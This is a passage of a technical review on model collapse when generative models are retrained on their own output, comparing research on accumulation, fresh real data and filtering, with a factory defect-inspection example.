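The way the models generated text makes it hard to say what caused the damage. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at every step and outputs the best one at the end. This method strongly favours likely text, so it could have made rare text rarer even with unlimited data. It also tends to repeat phrases. When the team penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original, which suggests that repetition was not the only cause.

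Two other choices probably made the damage smaller than it would be in an uncontrolled loop. The team took every generation's prompts from the original articles and used real validation text to pick the best model as the basis for the next generation.

### Loops of image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied the same problem in image generators. They named it Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD) by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes the three loops they compared. In the fully synthetic loop, each generator learns only from generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop adds the same fixed set of real images in every generation, and the fresh data loop adds new real images each time.

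Quality was measured as precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and diversity as recall, roughly the share of real variety that the generator can still produce (not the share of defects that a detector finds). Without enough fresh real data, precision or recall declined from generation to generation, noticeably within a few generations.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied whether the generators favoured quality over diversity when sampling. This matters for inspection because people usually select generated defects that look convincing, and a generator in mode collapse can have high precision even if it produces only one kind of scratch.

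Alemohammad and colleagues report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for StyleGAN2, a face generator. A pretrained network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID compares the means and spreads of the two sets. It is the same squared Wasserstein-2 distance, applied to features instead of pit widths, so readers cannot tell from a single FID value whether the images have lost variety or have all shifted in the same direction.

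According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the FID doubled by the fifth generation of the augmentation loop and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues count this as collapse because the images became worse. Others do not, because image quality stopped declining. A generator that stabilises at twice its original FID may still be too poor to train a plant's detector.

### Larger models that lose some skills and gain others

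Luo and colleagues repeated the wikitext2 experiment with Llama-3-8B, which has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125m. When they trained it repeatedly on text it had generated at a temperature of 1, its perplexity on real test text rose with every generation from the first to the fifth, so a larger model was not enough to prevent the decline. The generated text was also more predictable than human writing at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1, which means low temperatures are not the only cause of the narrowing.

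Their main experiments are closer to how developers use generated data. They started with five language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and a set of human-written questions and answers. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new questions, and a stronger external model, GPT-5-mini, checked and corrected the answers. The team added 500 of these examples to the training set, kept everything from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original model again on the whole set.

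The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after five rounds, averaged over three runs. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems, and the last column shows the average accuracy across GSM8K and three harder collections.

| Training data | GSM8K | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3% | 43.5% |
| Human examples only | 80.0% | 44.6% |
| Human examples plus questions imitating a few samples | 78.0% | 43.7% |
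| Human examples plus questions aimed at weak skills | 81.1% | 45.2% |

Adding imitated questions removed the gain from the human examples on GSM8K and left the model's overall accuracy about where it had started. But when Luo and colleagues estimated individual skills, they found that the model had become better at problems about data and money, in which it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, in which it was weak. They call this a polarisation of competence and report a similar pattern on the other tests.

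They attribute this to the questions the model writes. Without guidance, it mostly writes the kinds of questions it already handles well, so these come to dominate the training set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human questions need algebra, but only 50 of 2,500 generated ones do. Combining the two sets lowers the share of algebra from 10% to about 4%, even though every human question is kept. This dilution explains why a weak skill might stop improving, but not why it would fall below the starting model's level, unless training on the other questions also overwrote something the model had known.

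The skill estimates are also rough. Another language model labelled each question with the skills it requires, and no expert checked the labels. Luo and colleagues then assumed that the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly if it has all the required skills and a 10% chance otherwise. They call the resulting scores a heuristic. They did not re-estimate the skills after training on questions aimed at weak ones, so the higher accuracy in the last row of the table does not prove that those skills recovered. Since a stronger model supplied the final answers, the experiment also provides little evidence about loops in which a model also learns from its own mistakes.

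Repeated fine-tuning does not always make a model drift. Luo and colleagues cite *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* (2026), which found that a language model's behavioural traits mostly stabilised when it was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. The two findings are compatible because a model's behavioural traits can stay stable while its algebra gets worse.

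## How much real data prevents collapse, and why researchers disagree

Adding real data to every generation's training set slows the loss of rare cases, but researchers disagree widely on how much is needed to prevent collapse. Some have proved that one real example per generation is enough, while others find that even a small share of generated data does lasting harm. Most of these results are compatible because the researchers make different assumptions and define "collapse" differently.

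### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never define the term, and some switch from one definition to another. The definitions fall into three groups: rising error, distorted distributions, and weaker returns from more data. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for a generator of pit images.

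| Group | Definition of collapse | What happens to the pit images |
|---|---|---|
| Rising error | Catastrophic rise in average error | They soon become useless for training |
| Rising error | Any rise compared with real data alone | They are slightly worse than those of a generator trained on real pits |
| Rising error | Error that grows without limit | They keep getting worse and never level off |
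| Distorted distribution | Variance shrinks to zero | All pits end up with the same width |
| Distorted distribution | Clusters disappear or merge | Small and large pits turn into medium ones |
| Distorted distribution | The tail disappears | The widest pits are missing |
| Distorted distribution | Invented data appear | Some pits have shapes that no real pit has |
| Weaker returns | Error falls more slowly as data are added | Doubling the training set helps less than it did with real pits |

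(Schaeffer and colleagues also list the last definition among the distorted distributions, apparently by mistake.)

The error in the first three rows is an average over all real data, so it barely reflects rare cases. If rare cases make up 1% of the data and the model's error is initially the same on all cases, doubling its error on the rare ones raises the average by only 1%.

The error of the face generator StyleGAN2 rose and then levelled off in a training loop that kept its earlier data. Two research groups read this curve correctly but disagreed about whether it showed collapse, because they defined the term differently. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) counted only error that grows without limit, and wrote that "accumulating data avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it".

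### Keeping the old data

In a loop with accumulation, the developer keeps all earlier data and adds each new generated batch. The effect is easiest to see on an average, such as the mean width of pits. Suppose n real pits give an average width Y_1 with variance v. A generator learns this average and produces n new pits, whose average width is Y_1 plus a random error e_2 that also has variance v.

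With replacement, Y_(t+1) = Y_t + e_(t+1), so the variance of Y_t is t·v, which grows without limit as more batches are added, like the variance of the drifting mean in the bell-curve example.

With accumulation, the new batch is only one of t + 1 equal batches, and the others already average Y_t:

Y_(t+1) = (t·Y_t + Y_t + e_(t+1)) / (t + 1) = Y_t + e_(t+1)/(t + 1).

Dividing an error by t + 1 divides its variance by (t + 1)², so the total variance is

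v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds (π²/6)·v, or about 1.64v. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, credit this constant to Dey and Donoho (2024), who found it for bell curves, and show that it holds for almost any distribution.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. Test error kept rising when each generation's data replaced the earlier data, but stopped rising when the new data were added to them. This happened even though the share of real data was falling towards zero, since every generation added the same amount of generated data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the more realistic assumption for language models, because existing data stay on the internet after a model is trained. The error also seems to level off if developers accumulate data but train on a fixed-size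 sample of them, although Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof.

A variance of 1.64v is low only compared with replacement. If all t batches were real, the variance would be v/t, so after 100 batches the variance under accumulation is about 163 times as high. Using only the first real batch would also be better, since it gives a variance of v. The generated pits add noise and contain no information about real pits that the first batch lacked.

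The limit also depends on the generators' errors being purely random. Suppose instead that each generator makes pits wider than those it learned from by an amount d. The accumulated average is then too high by

d·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t),

which is 1.9d after 10 batches and 4.2d after 100. It has no upper limit, though it grows far more slowly than with replacement, where the corresponding errors are 9d and 99d.

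This may be one reason proofs for more general models have extra conditions. According to Amin and colleagues, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study accumulation in a broader setting, but their main result requires batches to grow with the number of generations. Larger batches would help with systematic errors as well as random ones, because many estimation methods have a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

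Xu and colleagues show how much such a bias matters when each generation learns only from the latest batch. In one of their examples, the bias is one divided by the square root of the batch size. The estimate stays accurate if the batches grow slightly faster than the square of the generation number, but not if they grow more slowly than the square. The tenth batch must therefore be more than 100 times as large as the first. Without the bias, growth slightly faster than the generation number would be enough.

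Most of these results describe averages over many runs. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), proves that some of them hold with probability 1 for linear regression and bell curves. It concludes that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the developer keeps the data.

### Adding fresh real data

Fresh real data, collected for each generation, can include a defect that the old archive never contained. In the earlier example, 1% of parts have a defect and each generation trains on 200 images drawn with replacement. Suppose a share g of these images are fresh photographs and the rest come from the previous generator.

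An error in the estimated share of defects passes to the next generation only through the generated images. It therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − g each time, and its variance shrinks by (1 − g)². Adding up the errors from all past generations gives a long-run variance of roughly

1 / (1 − (1 − g)²)

times that of one real sample of 200. This factor is 1.3 at g = 50% and 5.3 at g = 10%. With 20 fresh and 180 generated images, the developer thus knows the share of defects about as precisely as from 38 real photographs.

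The loop no longer loses the defect permanently, but the defect can still be missing from many training sets:

| Fresh photographs among 200 images | Generations without a defective part, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 200 | 13% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 0 | 99% |

A missing defect returns only when a new photograph shows it. With 20 new photographs per generation, this happens about once every five or six generations.

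A developer can also combine fresh data with accumulation. Amin and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance of an estimated mean when each new batch contains a fixed share of generated data. The table compares this variance with the variance under replacement, in multiples of the variance from one real batch. In both cases, the first batch is real.

| Generated share of later batches | Replacement, 10 batches | Replacement, 100 batches | Accumulation, 10 batches | Accumulation, 100 batches |
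|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When data accumulates and less than half of the new data is generated, the variance eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of batches, as it does with real data. When more than half is generated, the variance falls more slowly. At 90%, halving it eventually takes 32 times as many batches.

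These figures assume that nobody can tell real and generated examples apart. With 90% generated data, a developer who could average only the real examples would get a variance of 0.09 after 100 batches, compared with 0.78 for the whole collection. Recording each image's source when it is collected is therefore very useful, and it takes almost no effort.

Amin and colleagues find the same threshold of one half for classifiers. In their model, every input is real, but a share α of the new labels comes from the previous classifier, as when a plant mixes pseudo-labels with inspectors' labels. If α exceeds one half, most of the new labels are wrong wherever the previous classifier was wrong, and a new classifier that follows the majority can keep making the same mistake however many examples it gets. They prove this for a very simple case, in which the classifier only has to find a cutoff on one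 measurement.

They also construct learning methods that find the correct rule at any level of contamination, if computing time is ignored. However, they assume that correct labels are spread randomly over all inputs. If a plant's inspectors check only certain kinds of parts, training could stall even when far fewer than half of the labels come from the AI model.

Bertrand and colleagues (2023) proved that the error stays bounded if the share of real data stays above a certain level and several other conditions hold. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the results on accumulation show, although readers sometimes take them as a minimum requirement. The proof also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading language model that does.

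### How diffusion models lose detail

Two papers from 2026 by the same Cambridge researchers examine how fresh data affects diffusion models, the type of generator that the shaver and ball-screw teams used. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* shows that an error made m generations ago counts (1 − g)^(2m) as much as a new one, the same factor as in the defect example. After ten generations, 12% of an error's effect remains at g = 10%, and about one millionth remains at g = 50%.

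The researchers tested this on artificial data that formed clusters in ten dimensions. Over 20 generations with 10% fresh data, the points progressively dispersed. With 50%, the clusters spread visibly but kept their structure, and with 90% they remained stable. The formula applies only if each generation learns its training data accurately. In the worst case, the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Images may require far fewer examples because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

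In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) identify damage that occurs even when every generation learns perfectly. For numerical reasons, a diffusion model usually stops removing noise just before the end of the process, which leaves a trace of noise in its output. The next model learns this trace as part of the data and adds its own.

They prove that the loop settles at a fixed mixture. A share g(1 − g)^k of its data has gone through k + 1 rounds of blurring, so less fresh data means that more of the mixture has been through many rounds. The blurring affects the distribution's fine structure most, including its tails and separate clusters. They rank features of the distribution by degree, where the average has degree 1 and finer features have higher degrees. It follows from their mixture that a feature of degree j keeps the fraction

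g·a / (1 − (1 − g)·a), with a = e^(−j·t_0/2),

of its original strength. For t_0 = 0.01 and g = 10%, the average keeps 95% and a feature of degree 20 keeps 49%. At g = 50%, they keep 99% and 83%.

How much this matters in practice depends on the stopping time, t_0. If t_0 were ten times smaller, the degree-20 feature would keep 91% even with 10% fresh data. Khelifa and colleagues propose moving the stopping time closer to zero with each generation and prove that this eventually removes the accumulated blurring if the models make no other errors.

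In these loops, clusters spread out and merge, whereas repeatedly fitting a bell curve typically makes it narrower. A plant that checks only whether its generated defects are becoming too similar could therefore miss the kind of collapse that diffusion models are prone to.

### When more data stop helping

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more pessimistic. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it argues that mixing real and generated data does not prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The paper concerns the eighth definition of collapse, in which more data bring less improvement than they should.

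The earlier example of estimating scratch brightness shows how this can happen. Real measurements have a variance of 1, and generated ones are too bright by d = 0.3 on average. If a share w of N pooled measurements is generated, the expected squared error is approximately

1/N + (w·d)².

The first term shrinks as the developer adds data, but the second stays the same. At w = 10%, the second term is 0.0009, which equals the error from a dataset of about 1,100 real measurements. Beyond that size, adding more of the same mixture helps less and less, and the error cannot fall below 0.0009, whereas with real data alone it would fall towards zero.

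At w = 1%, the second term equals the error from about 111,000 real measurements. A developer with a few hundred pictures of defects would not notice it, but one with billions of examples might. A single round of training on a mixture of real and generated data can cause the effect without any loop, but only if the generated share and its systematic error stay constant as the data grow. A developer can avoid it by giving the generated examples less weight as real ones accumulate.

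### One real example per generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; expanded version in *Physical Review Letters*, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. It studies exponential families, a group of relatively simple statistical models that includes those for coin flips and Poisson counts. Such a model collapses when it is repeatedly trained only on its own output by maximum likelihood, the usual method. Adding a single outside example in every generation can prevent this, even with an enormous number of generated examples.

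By collapse they mean that the model ends up able to produce only a few possibilities. The loop avoids this if the model's parameters θ keep varying within a stable distribution. With m outside examples per generation and no other safeguards, this distribution is

p(θ) = c·e^(−2m·D(q, θ)),

where D measures how far the model is from the distribution q of the outside examples, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no such c exists, the model collapses.

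The formula does not depend on the number of generated examples. With m fresh examples per generation, the estimated mean of a Poisson count varies as much as an estimate from only 2m real examples, so one fresh example per generation leaves a model about as accurate as one fitted to two real examples. For the 1% defect, the formula implies that 91% of 200-image training sets contain no defective part, which matches the table above. The loop has not collapsed in the sense of Jangjoo and colleagues, but it would be useless for training an inspection camera.

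The outside example can also lead the model to the wrong parameters. In one simulation, Jangjoo and colleagues supplied an example with a fixed value, and over ten million iterations the model's parameters fluctuated around those that fit this value. An unusual example from a plant would have the same effect if the developer reused it in every generation.

A prior, which is a built-in preference for certain parameter values, can sometimes replace the outside example. With an exponential prior and no outside data, however, the mean of the Poisson count still went to zero.

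News coverage made the result sound more general than it is. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding a single human-made data point to an AI's training data can bypass collapse. The proof covers only simple models and requires such a point in every generation. Jangjoo and colleagues note that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data and operate in a very different regime. In King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, Roudi says more cautiously that the simple model provides a foundation for principles that will matter in building future AI.

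The proof also assumes that the model samples with the probabilities it has learned. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) covers sampling at low temperature, which favours likely outputs. It proves that one output almost always comes to dominate the data completely, and adds that its results still hold when a limited amount of outside data arrives in each generation.

In the defect example, at a temperature of 0.9 and with very large training sets, the share of defective parts settles at 0.7% instead of 1% if half of the images are fresh. With 10% fresh images it settles at 0.18%, and with one in 200 it falls below 0.01%. Fresh data have to counteract a loss that recurs in every generation, so one fresh example is not nearly enough.

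### One loop, several verdicts

Researchers can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether a loop has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. In the loop with 20 fresh photographs and 180 generated images per generation, if the generators make only random errors, the variance of the estimated defect share levels off at about 5.3 times that of a fully real sample. This loop has not collapsed by the definition of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because its error does not grow without limit, but it has by the definition of Alemohammad and colleagues, because its error is higher than with real data alone. The defect is missing from 45% of the training sets, so a plant engineer would probably agree that the loop has collapsed.

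If the developer uses 2,000 images per generation and keeps the same proportions, the variance falls to about a tenth. More data therefore still help, and the loop has not collapsed in the sense of *Strong Model Collapse*. This changes if each generator also makes a systematic error d. The long-run error in the training data is then

d·(1 − g)/g,

which is 9d at g = 10% and d at g = 50%, however many images the developer uses. Accumulation with the same fresh share leads to the same final error, only much more slowly.

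The amount of real data a loop needs depends on what the developer wants to preserve and on the errors the generator makes. When the errors are random and small, a modest share of fresh data keeps averages stable. If the generator consistently favours certain outputs, a low share of fresh data lets its bias build up to several times the original size. For rare cases, the number of fresh photographs that show them matters more than the percentage of fresh data. If a defect appears in 1% of photographs and 10% of each generation's images are fresh, a set of 200 images includes a fresh example of the defect once in five or six generations, while a set of 20,000 includes about 20 every time.

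Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that linked replacement or accumulation to any definition of collapse other than average error. The best-known evidence that accumulation prevents collapse therefore does not show that rare cases survive. Accumulation keeps every rare example already in the archive but cannot supply missing ones.

### AI-written text on the web

A loop is possible for language models because developers train them on web pages that may contain earlier models' output. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such pages are. The researchers ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers of language models routinely use. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

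In early 2026 the share was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The .edu and .gov figures are close to the detector's error rate, since it also flagged about 1% of all pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Among pages published since that release, the share was 35%. This figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as the Pew Research Center acknowledges, these are not a random sample. In a check on about 62,000 pages, a stronger commercial detector agreed with the original one on 96% of them. Much of that agreement is easy to reach, because most pages show no signs of AI. However, the two detectors also gave reasonably close overall shares and showed the same upward trend.

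If a developer trained on such a snapshot without filtering it, and the remaining 90% of pages were fresh human writing, the formulas above would put the variance of the random error only 1% higher than with human text alone. The systematic error would settle at 0.11d. With 35% AI text, the variance would be 14% higher and the systematic error would settle at 0.54d. These figures are rough, because real web text comes from many models, people edit it and choose what to publish, and developers filter what they collect. But they suggest that systematic errors shared by the models are a bigger concern than random error at these levels of AI text.

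Bestvater and colleagues measured some of these habits. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became more than twice as common. The next model will learn these habits as ordinary written English. However, the counts do not show that each new model exaggerates them further, and the typical AI words became slightly less common between late 2025 and early 2026.

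Contamination also depends on which models learn from which. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. Across a wide range of settings, it finds that a model collapses in the long run if and only if data can reach it from an unstable source, directly or through other models. In its example, one model trains entirely on generated data without collapsing, because the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources.

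### What is known about current language models

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that leading language models are unlikely to suffer a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because their developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. Meta, for instance, trained the first three generations of its Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Leading developers also have large collections of text from before AI writing became common. A plant that has 50 photographs of defects and deletes old images to save storage meets none of these conditions, so it cannot rely on this argument.

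They also estimate how many generations it would take until only one kind of output remained in a loop with replacement. Their formula makes this number proportional to the number of examples times the entropy of the data, a measure of variety. It cannot be right for very varied data, because after about twice as many generations as there are examples, all the examples will typically be copies of a single original, however varied the data were at the start. But there are a quadrillion tokens of public text, so their conclusion that total collapse is no present threat still holds.

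Total collapse is the wrong measure for rare knowledge, though, because a fact mentioned only five times disappears from such a loop about as quickly in a huge collection as in a small one. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how quickly.

Benchmark results do not answer this question. New language models have kept scoring higher as AI text has spread across the web, which is good evidence that current levels of contamination have not caused a catastrophic rise in average error. It is weaker evidence that AI text has done no harm, because larger models, better training methods and better filters could have offset any harm.

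An average score can also rise while a model loses rare knowledge. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about rare machine faults. If a new model's accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on the other 990 questions but falls from 80% to 40% on those 10, its overall score rises from 80% to 84.6%.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 as evidence that diversity is already declining. But a model's answers can become more uniform for other reasons, such as training it to give the answers that human raters prefer. To attribute a loss to training on earlier models' output, researchers would need to test successive models on the same rare facts, count how many different answers each gives, and know how much of its training data came from earlier models. Outsiders usually cannot check where the training data came from, so models could be gradually losing rare knowledge while still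 improving on benchmarks.

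## Filtering and checking generated data before training

Developers can also check generated examples and discard the bad ones before training. The verifier, which decides which examples enter the training set, can be a person, a program, a physical test or another model. Filtering can stop errors from building up over generations of models, but a verifier that rejects too many unusual examples removes examples of rare defects from the training data.

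### Where the outside information comes from

Suppose a generator has learned from 50 photographs of pits, and an inspector who has seen hundreds of real pits rejects a generated one because its edge is too smooth. The training set then reflects some of the inspector's experience.

Inspectors can spot faults that nobody has written down, but they are slow and can hardly judge vibration signals. Physical measurement is more reliable but cannot be used on a pit that exists only in a generated image. Plants can still use measurements to settle doubtful labels on real parts and to set limits for generated ones. A program can apply these limits as rules, such as rejecting a motor record in which power does not equal speed times torque. It applies them consistently but misses any error the rules do not cover. A scoring model is fast and needs no written rules, but it adds little if it was trained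 on the same 50 photographs as the generator.

### When filtering improves the next model

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression, where an output y depends on inputs x through unknown coefficients θ*, plus random noise. A developer estimates the coefficients from real data, generates new outputs from the estimate, filters them, and estimates again from the accepted ones alone. The verifier accepts an example if

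|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here θ_c is the verifier's centre, the coefficients on which it bases its decisions. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true θ*. The developer sees only the verifier's yes-or-no decisions.

The simplest case has one coefficient, such as the mean width of pits. Suppose the true mean is 0.40 mm with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, and a generator trained on 25 real pits has by chance learned a mean of 0.43 mm. A verifier accepts only pits between 0.31 and 0.51 mm wide, a range centred on 0.41 mm. This rejects more wide pits than narrow ones, and the accepted pits average 0.416 mm. About 29% of the gap between the generator's mean and the centre of the verifier's range remains. The error in the mean has roughly halved, from 0.030 to 0.016 mm.

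For the general case, Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared error after one round, divided by the noise variance, is approximately the sum over all coefficients of

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ².

With real data alone, each coefficient contributes 1/μ², where μ² measures how much the real data reveal about it (25 in the example). The number of accepted synthetic examples is n₁. The factor m₂ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much variance is left after filtering, while m₁ and m₃ come from the verifier's bias and vanish if its centre is correct. An unbiased verifier therefore improves the estimate once

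n₁ > m₂μ²/(1 − m₂²).

In the pit example, m₂ is 0.29, so eight accepted pits would be enough. Adding more reduces only the first term, not the bias.

Repeating the procedure moves the estimate ever closer to the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared gap after k rounds is at most

ρ^(2k) · (initial squared gap) + sampling noise,

with ρ below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Without a verifier there is no such pull, and the estimate only wanders. Strictness affects how fast the estimate reaches the centre but does not change where it ends up. In the example, the mean goes from 0.43 to 0.416 to 0.412 and settles at 0.41 mm.

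Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the verifier is compared with the real data. An average of 25 real pits is typically off by 0.02 mm. With plenty of generated pits, one round of filtering lowers the expected squared error if the verifier's centre is within about 0.027 mm of the truth, but many rounds do so only if it is within 0.020 mm. Between those two distances, the first round helps and later rounds undo the gain. With 400 real pits, the typical error is 0.005 mm, and a verifier that is off by 0.01 mm ends up making the estimate worse.

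### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first simulated regression with eight coefficients, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones. As the formula predicts, one round of filtering improved the estimate when the verifier's bias was small and made it worse when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds, as the sample grew from 100 to 5,500, a biased verifier pulled the estimate away from the truth and to the verifier's centre.

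In one experiment, a small image generator was trained on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A second network scored how real each generated digit looked, and the top-scoring 10% of images of each digit went into the next training set. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality declined severely.

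The best verifier, however, was trained on 60,000 real images. Anyone with that many images could get a better score by training the generator on them directly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. A plant with 50 photographs of defects faces the same problem, unless its verifier draws on another source of knowledge, such as an inspector's experience.

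The third test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. The verifier kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the model trained on filtered summaries improved and then levelled off, while the one trained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around its starting score. The outside information was again expensive, because the verifier needed a human-written summary of every article.

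### How a good filter loses unusual defects

Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated defect images are unusual but valid, and a verifier accepts 95% of the common images and 50% of the unusual ones. It accepts 855 common and 50 unusual images, so the unusual share falls from 10% to 5.5%. The overall acceptance rate of 90.5% does not reveal this drop, or that 50 of the 95 rejected images were unusual but valid.

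If the next generator learns this mixture perfectly and the same verifier filters its output, the share falls to 3.0% after the second pass, 1.6% after the third and 0.4% after the fifth. As with sampling at a low temperature, larger batches do not prevent this decline.

Keeping the old data slows the loss of unusual data but does not stop it. If each filtered batch is the same size as the original real batch and is added to the archive, unusual data makes up 3.7% of the archive after 10 batches and 1.3% after 100. This share keeps falling roughly in proportion to t^(−0.47), where t is the number of batches.

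Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for normal distributions. In each generation, the developer keeps the fraction of generated data closest to a target and adds it to all earlier data. Without selection, accumulating data preserves nearly all of the variance, about 99% with 200 samples per generation. With selection, the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, at a rate of t^(−ψ) or faster, where t is the number of generations and ψ is positive and tends to be larger for stricter selection. Their simulations show this loss of variance both when new data replaces earlier data and when it is added to it.

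Qiao and colleagues are concerned with hospitals and banks, which may not pool their records and so judge synthetic data against a narrow local sample. A factory with examples of only small pits has the same problem. To address this, they compute a shared reference from several sites without exchanging the raw data, and report that it reduces the loss of diversity.

This does not contradict the theory of Yi and colleagues, who measure the error of the coefficients, not the variety of the output. In the pit example, the accepted widths have a standard deviation of only 0.054 mm, so a generator that learned the spread as well as the mean would produce far fewer wide pits. The proof by Qiao and colleagues also assumes a quota, such as the best 10%, which removes the same share in every generation even if every image is fine, whereas a fixed limit removes less and less as the data narrow. The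 direction of the bias also depends on the score. In the ball-screw study, selection left large pits overrepresented.

Quotas for each type of defect, like those Yi and colleagues set for each digit, protect the types a developer knows about. In the example, counting each accepted unusual image 1.9 times (95% divided by 50%) would restore their 10% share. Both remedies require someone to recognise the unusual images.

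### Proposed filters without a new source of information

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives error bounds for models that filter their outputs by their own confidence, without a new outside check in every round. This filtering may stabilise recursive training, but the confidence comes from the same training data as the outputs, so it can't help decide whether a strange-looking pit is an error or a real type of damage that was missing from those data.

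Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a network to select generated data that pull the next estimate towards a reference calculated from examples labelled as good. The result can be no better than the reference, as with the verifier's centre. They also claim to prevent collapse with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that the random error shrinks to zero over the generations, which they justify by letting the sample size grow.

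A method published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 received press coverage, for example from Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*. The preprint by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), *ForTIFAI*, describes it in detail. It rests on the observation that a language model gives higher probabilities to text it has generated than to unfamiliar text. Ordinary training penalises the model by −ln p, where p is its probability for the correct next token. The new penalty, truncated cross-entropy, is

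−ln p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ.

With γ = 0.9, tokens that the model predicts with more than 90% confidence no longer influence training. This method filters tokens during training rather than documents before training.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested it on two models with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all earlier text and the team added new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. The table shows average scores on grammar, common sense and recall of training facts when the text came from Wikipedia.

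| Model and penalty | Human text only | After five rounds of rewriting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 |
| Llama, truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 |
| Gemma, truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 |

The truncated penalty gave better scores throughout, but the scores dropped just as much. Most of the advantage was already present with purely human text, so it is not evidence that the penalty protects against collapse. On a second data set with added mathematics and common-sense tasks, the drop was slightly smaller for Llama and about the same for Gemma.

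The headline figure, that models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, comes from a different test. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues counted the rounds before Llama's recall of facts from the first portion of text fell below 75%. Recall fell below that level between the first and second rounds with the ordinary penalty and after about three rounds with the new one. This is some evidence that the new penalty delays the decline, but it comes from one model and one threshold, and it measures how many rounds recall lasted, not the share of synthetic data a model can tolerate. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7 times without explaining the difference.

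The threshold γ also has to be chosen carefully. In a simulation with a bell curve, a γ of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that studies of such remedies measure collapse but not the effect on a model's confidence. That effect matters wherever a plant uses confidence to decide which parts a person sees. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for diffusion models, so for now it is of little use to a team that generates inspection images.

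### Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

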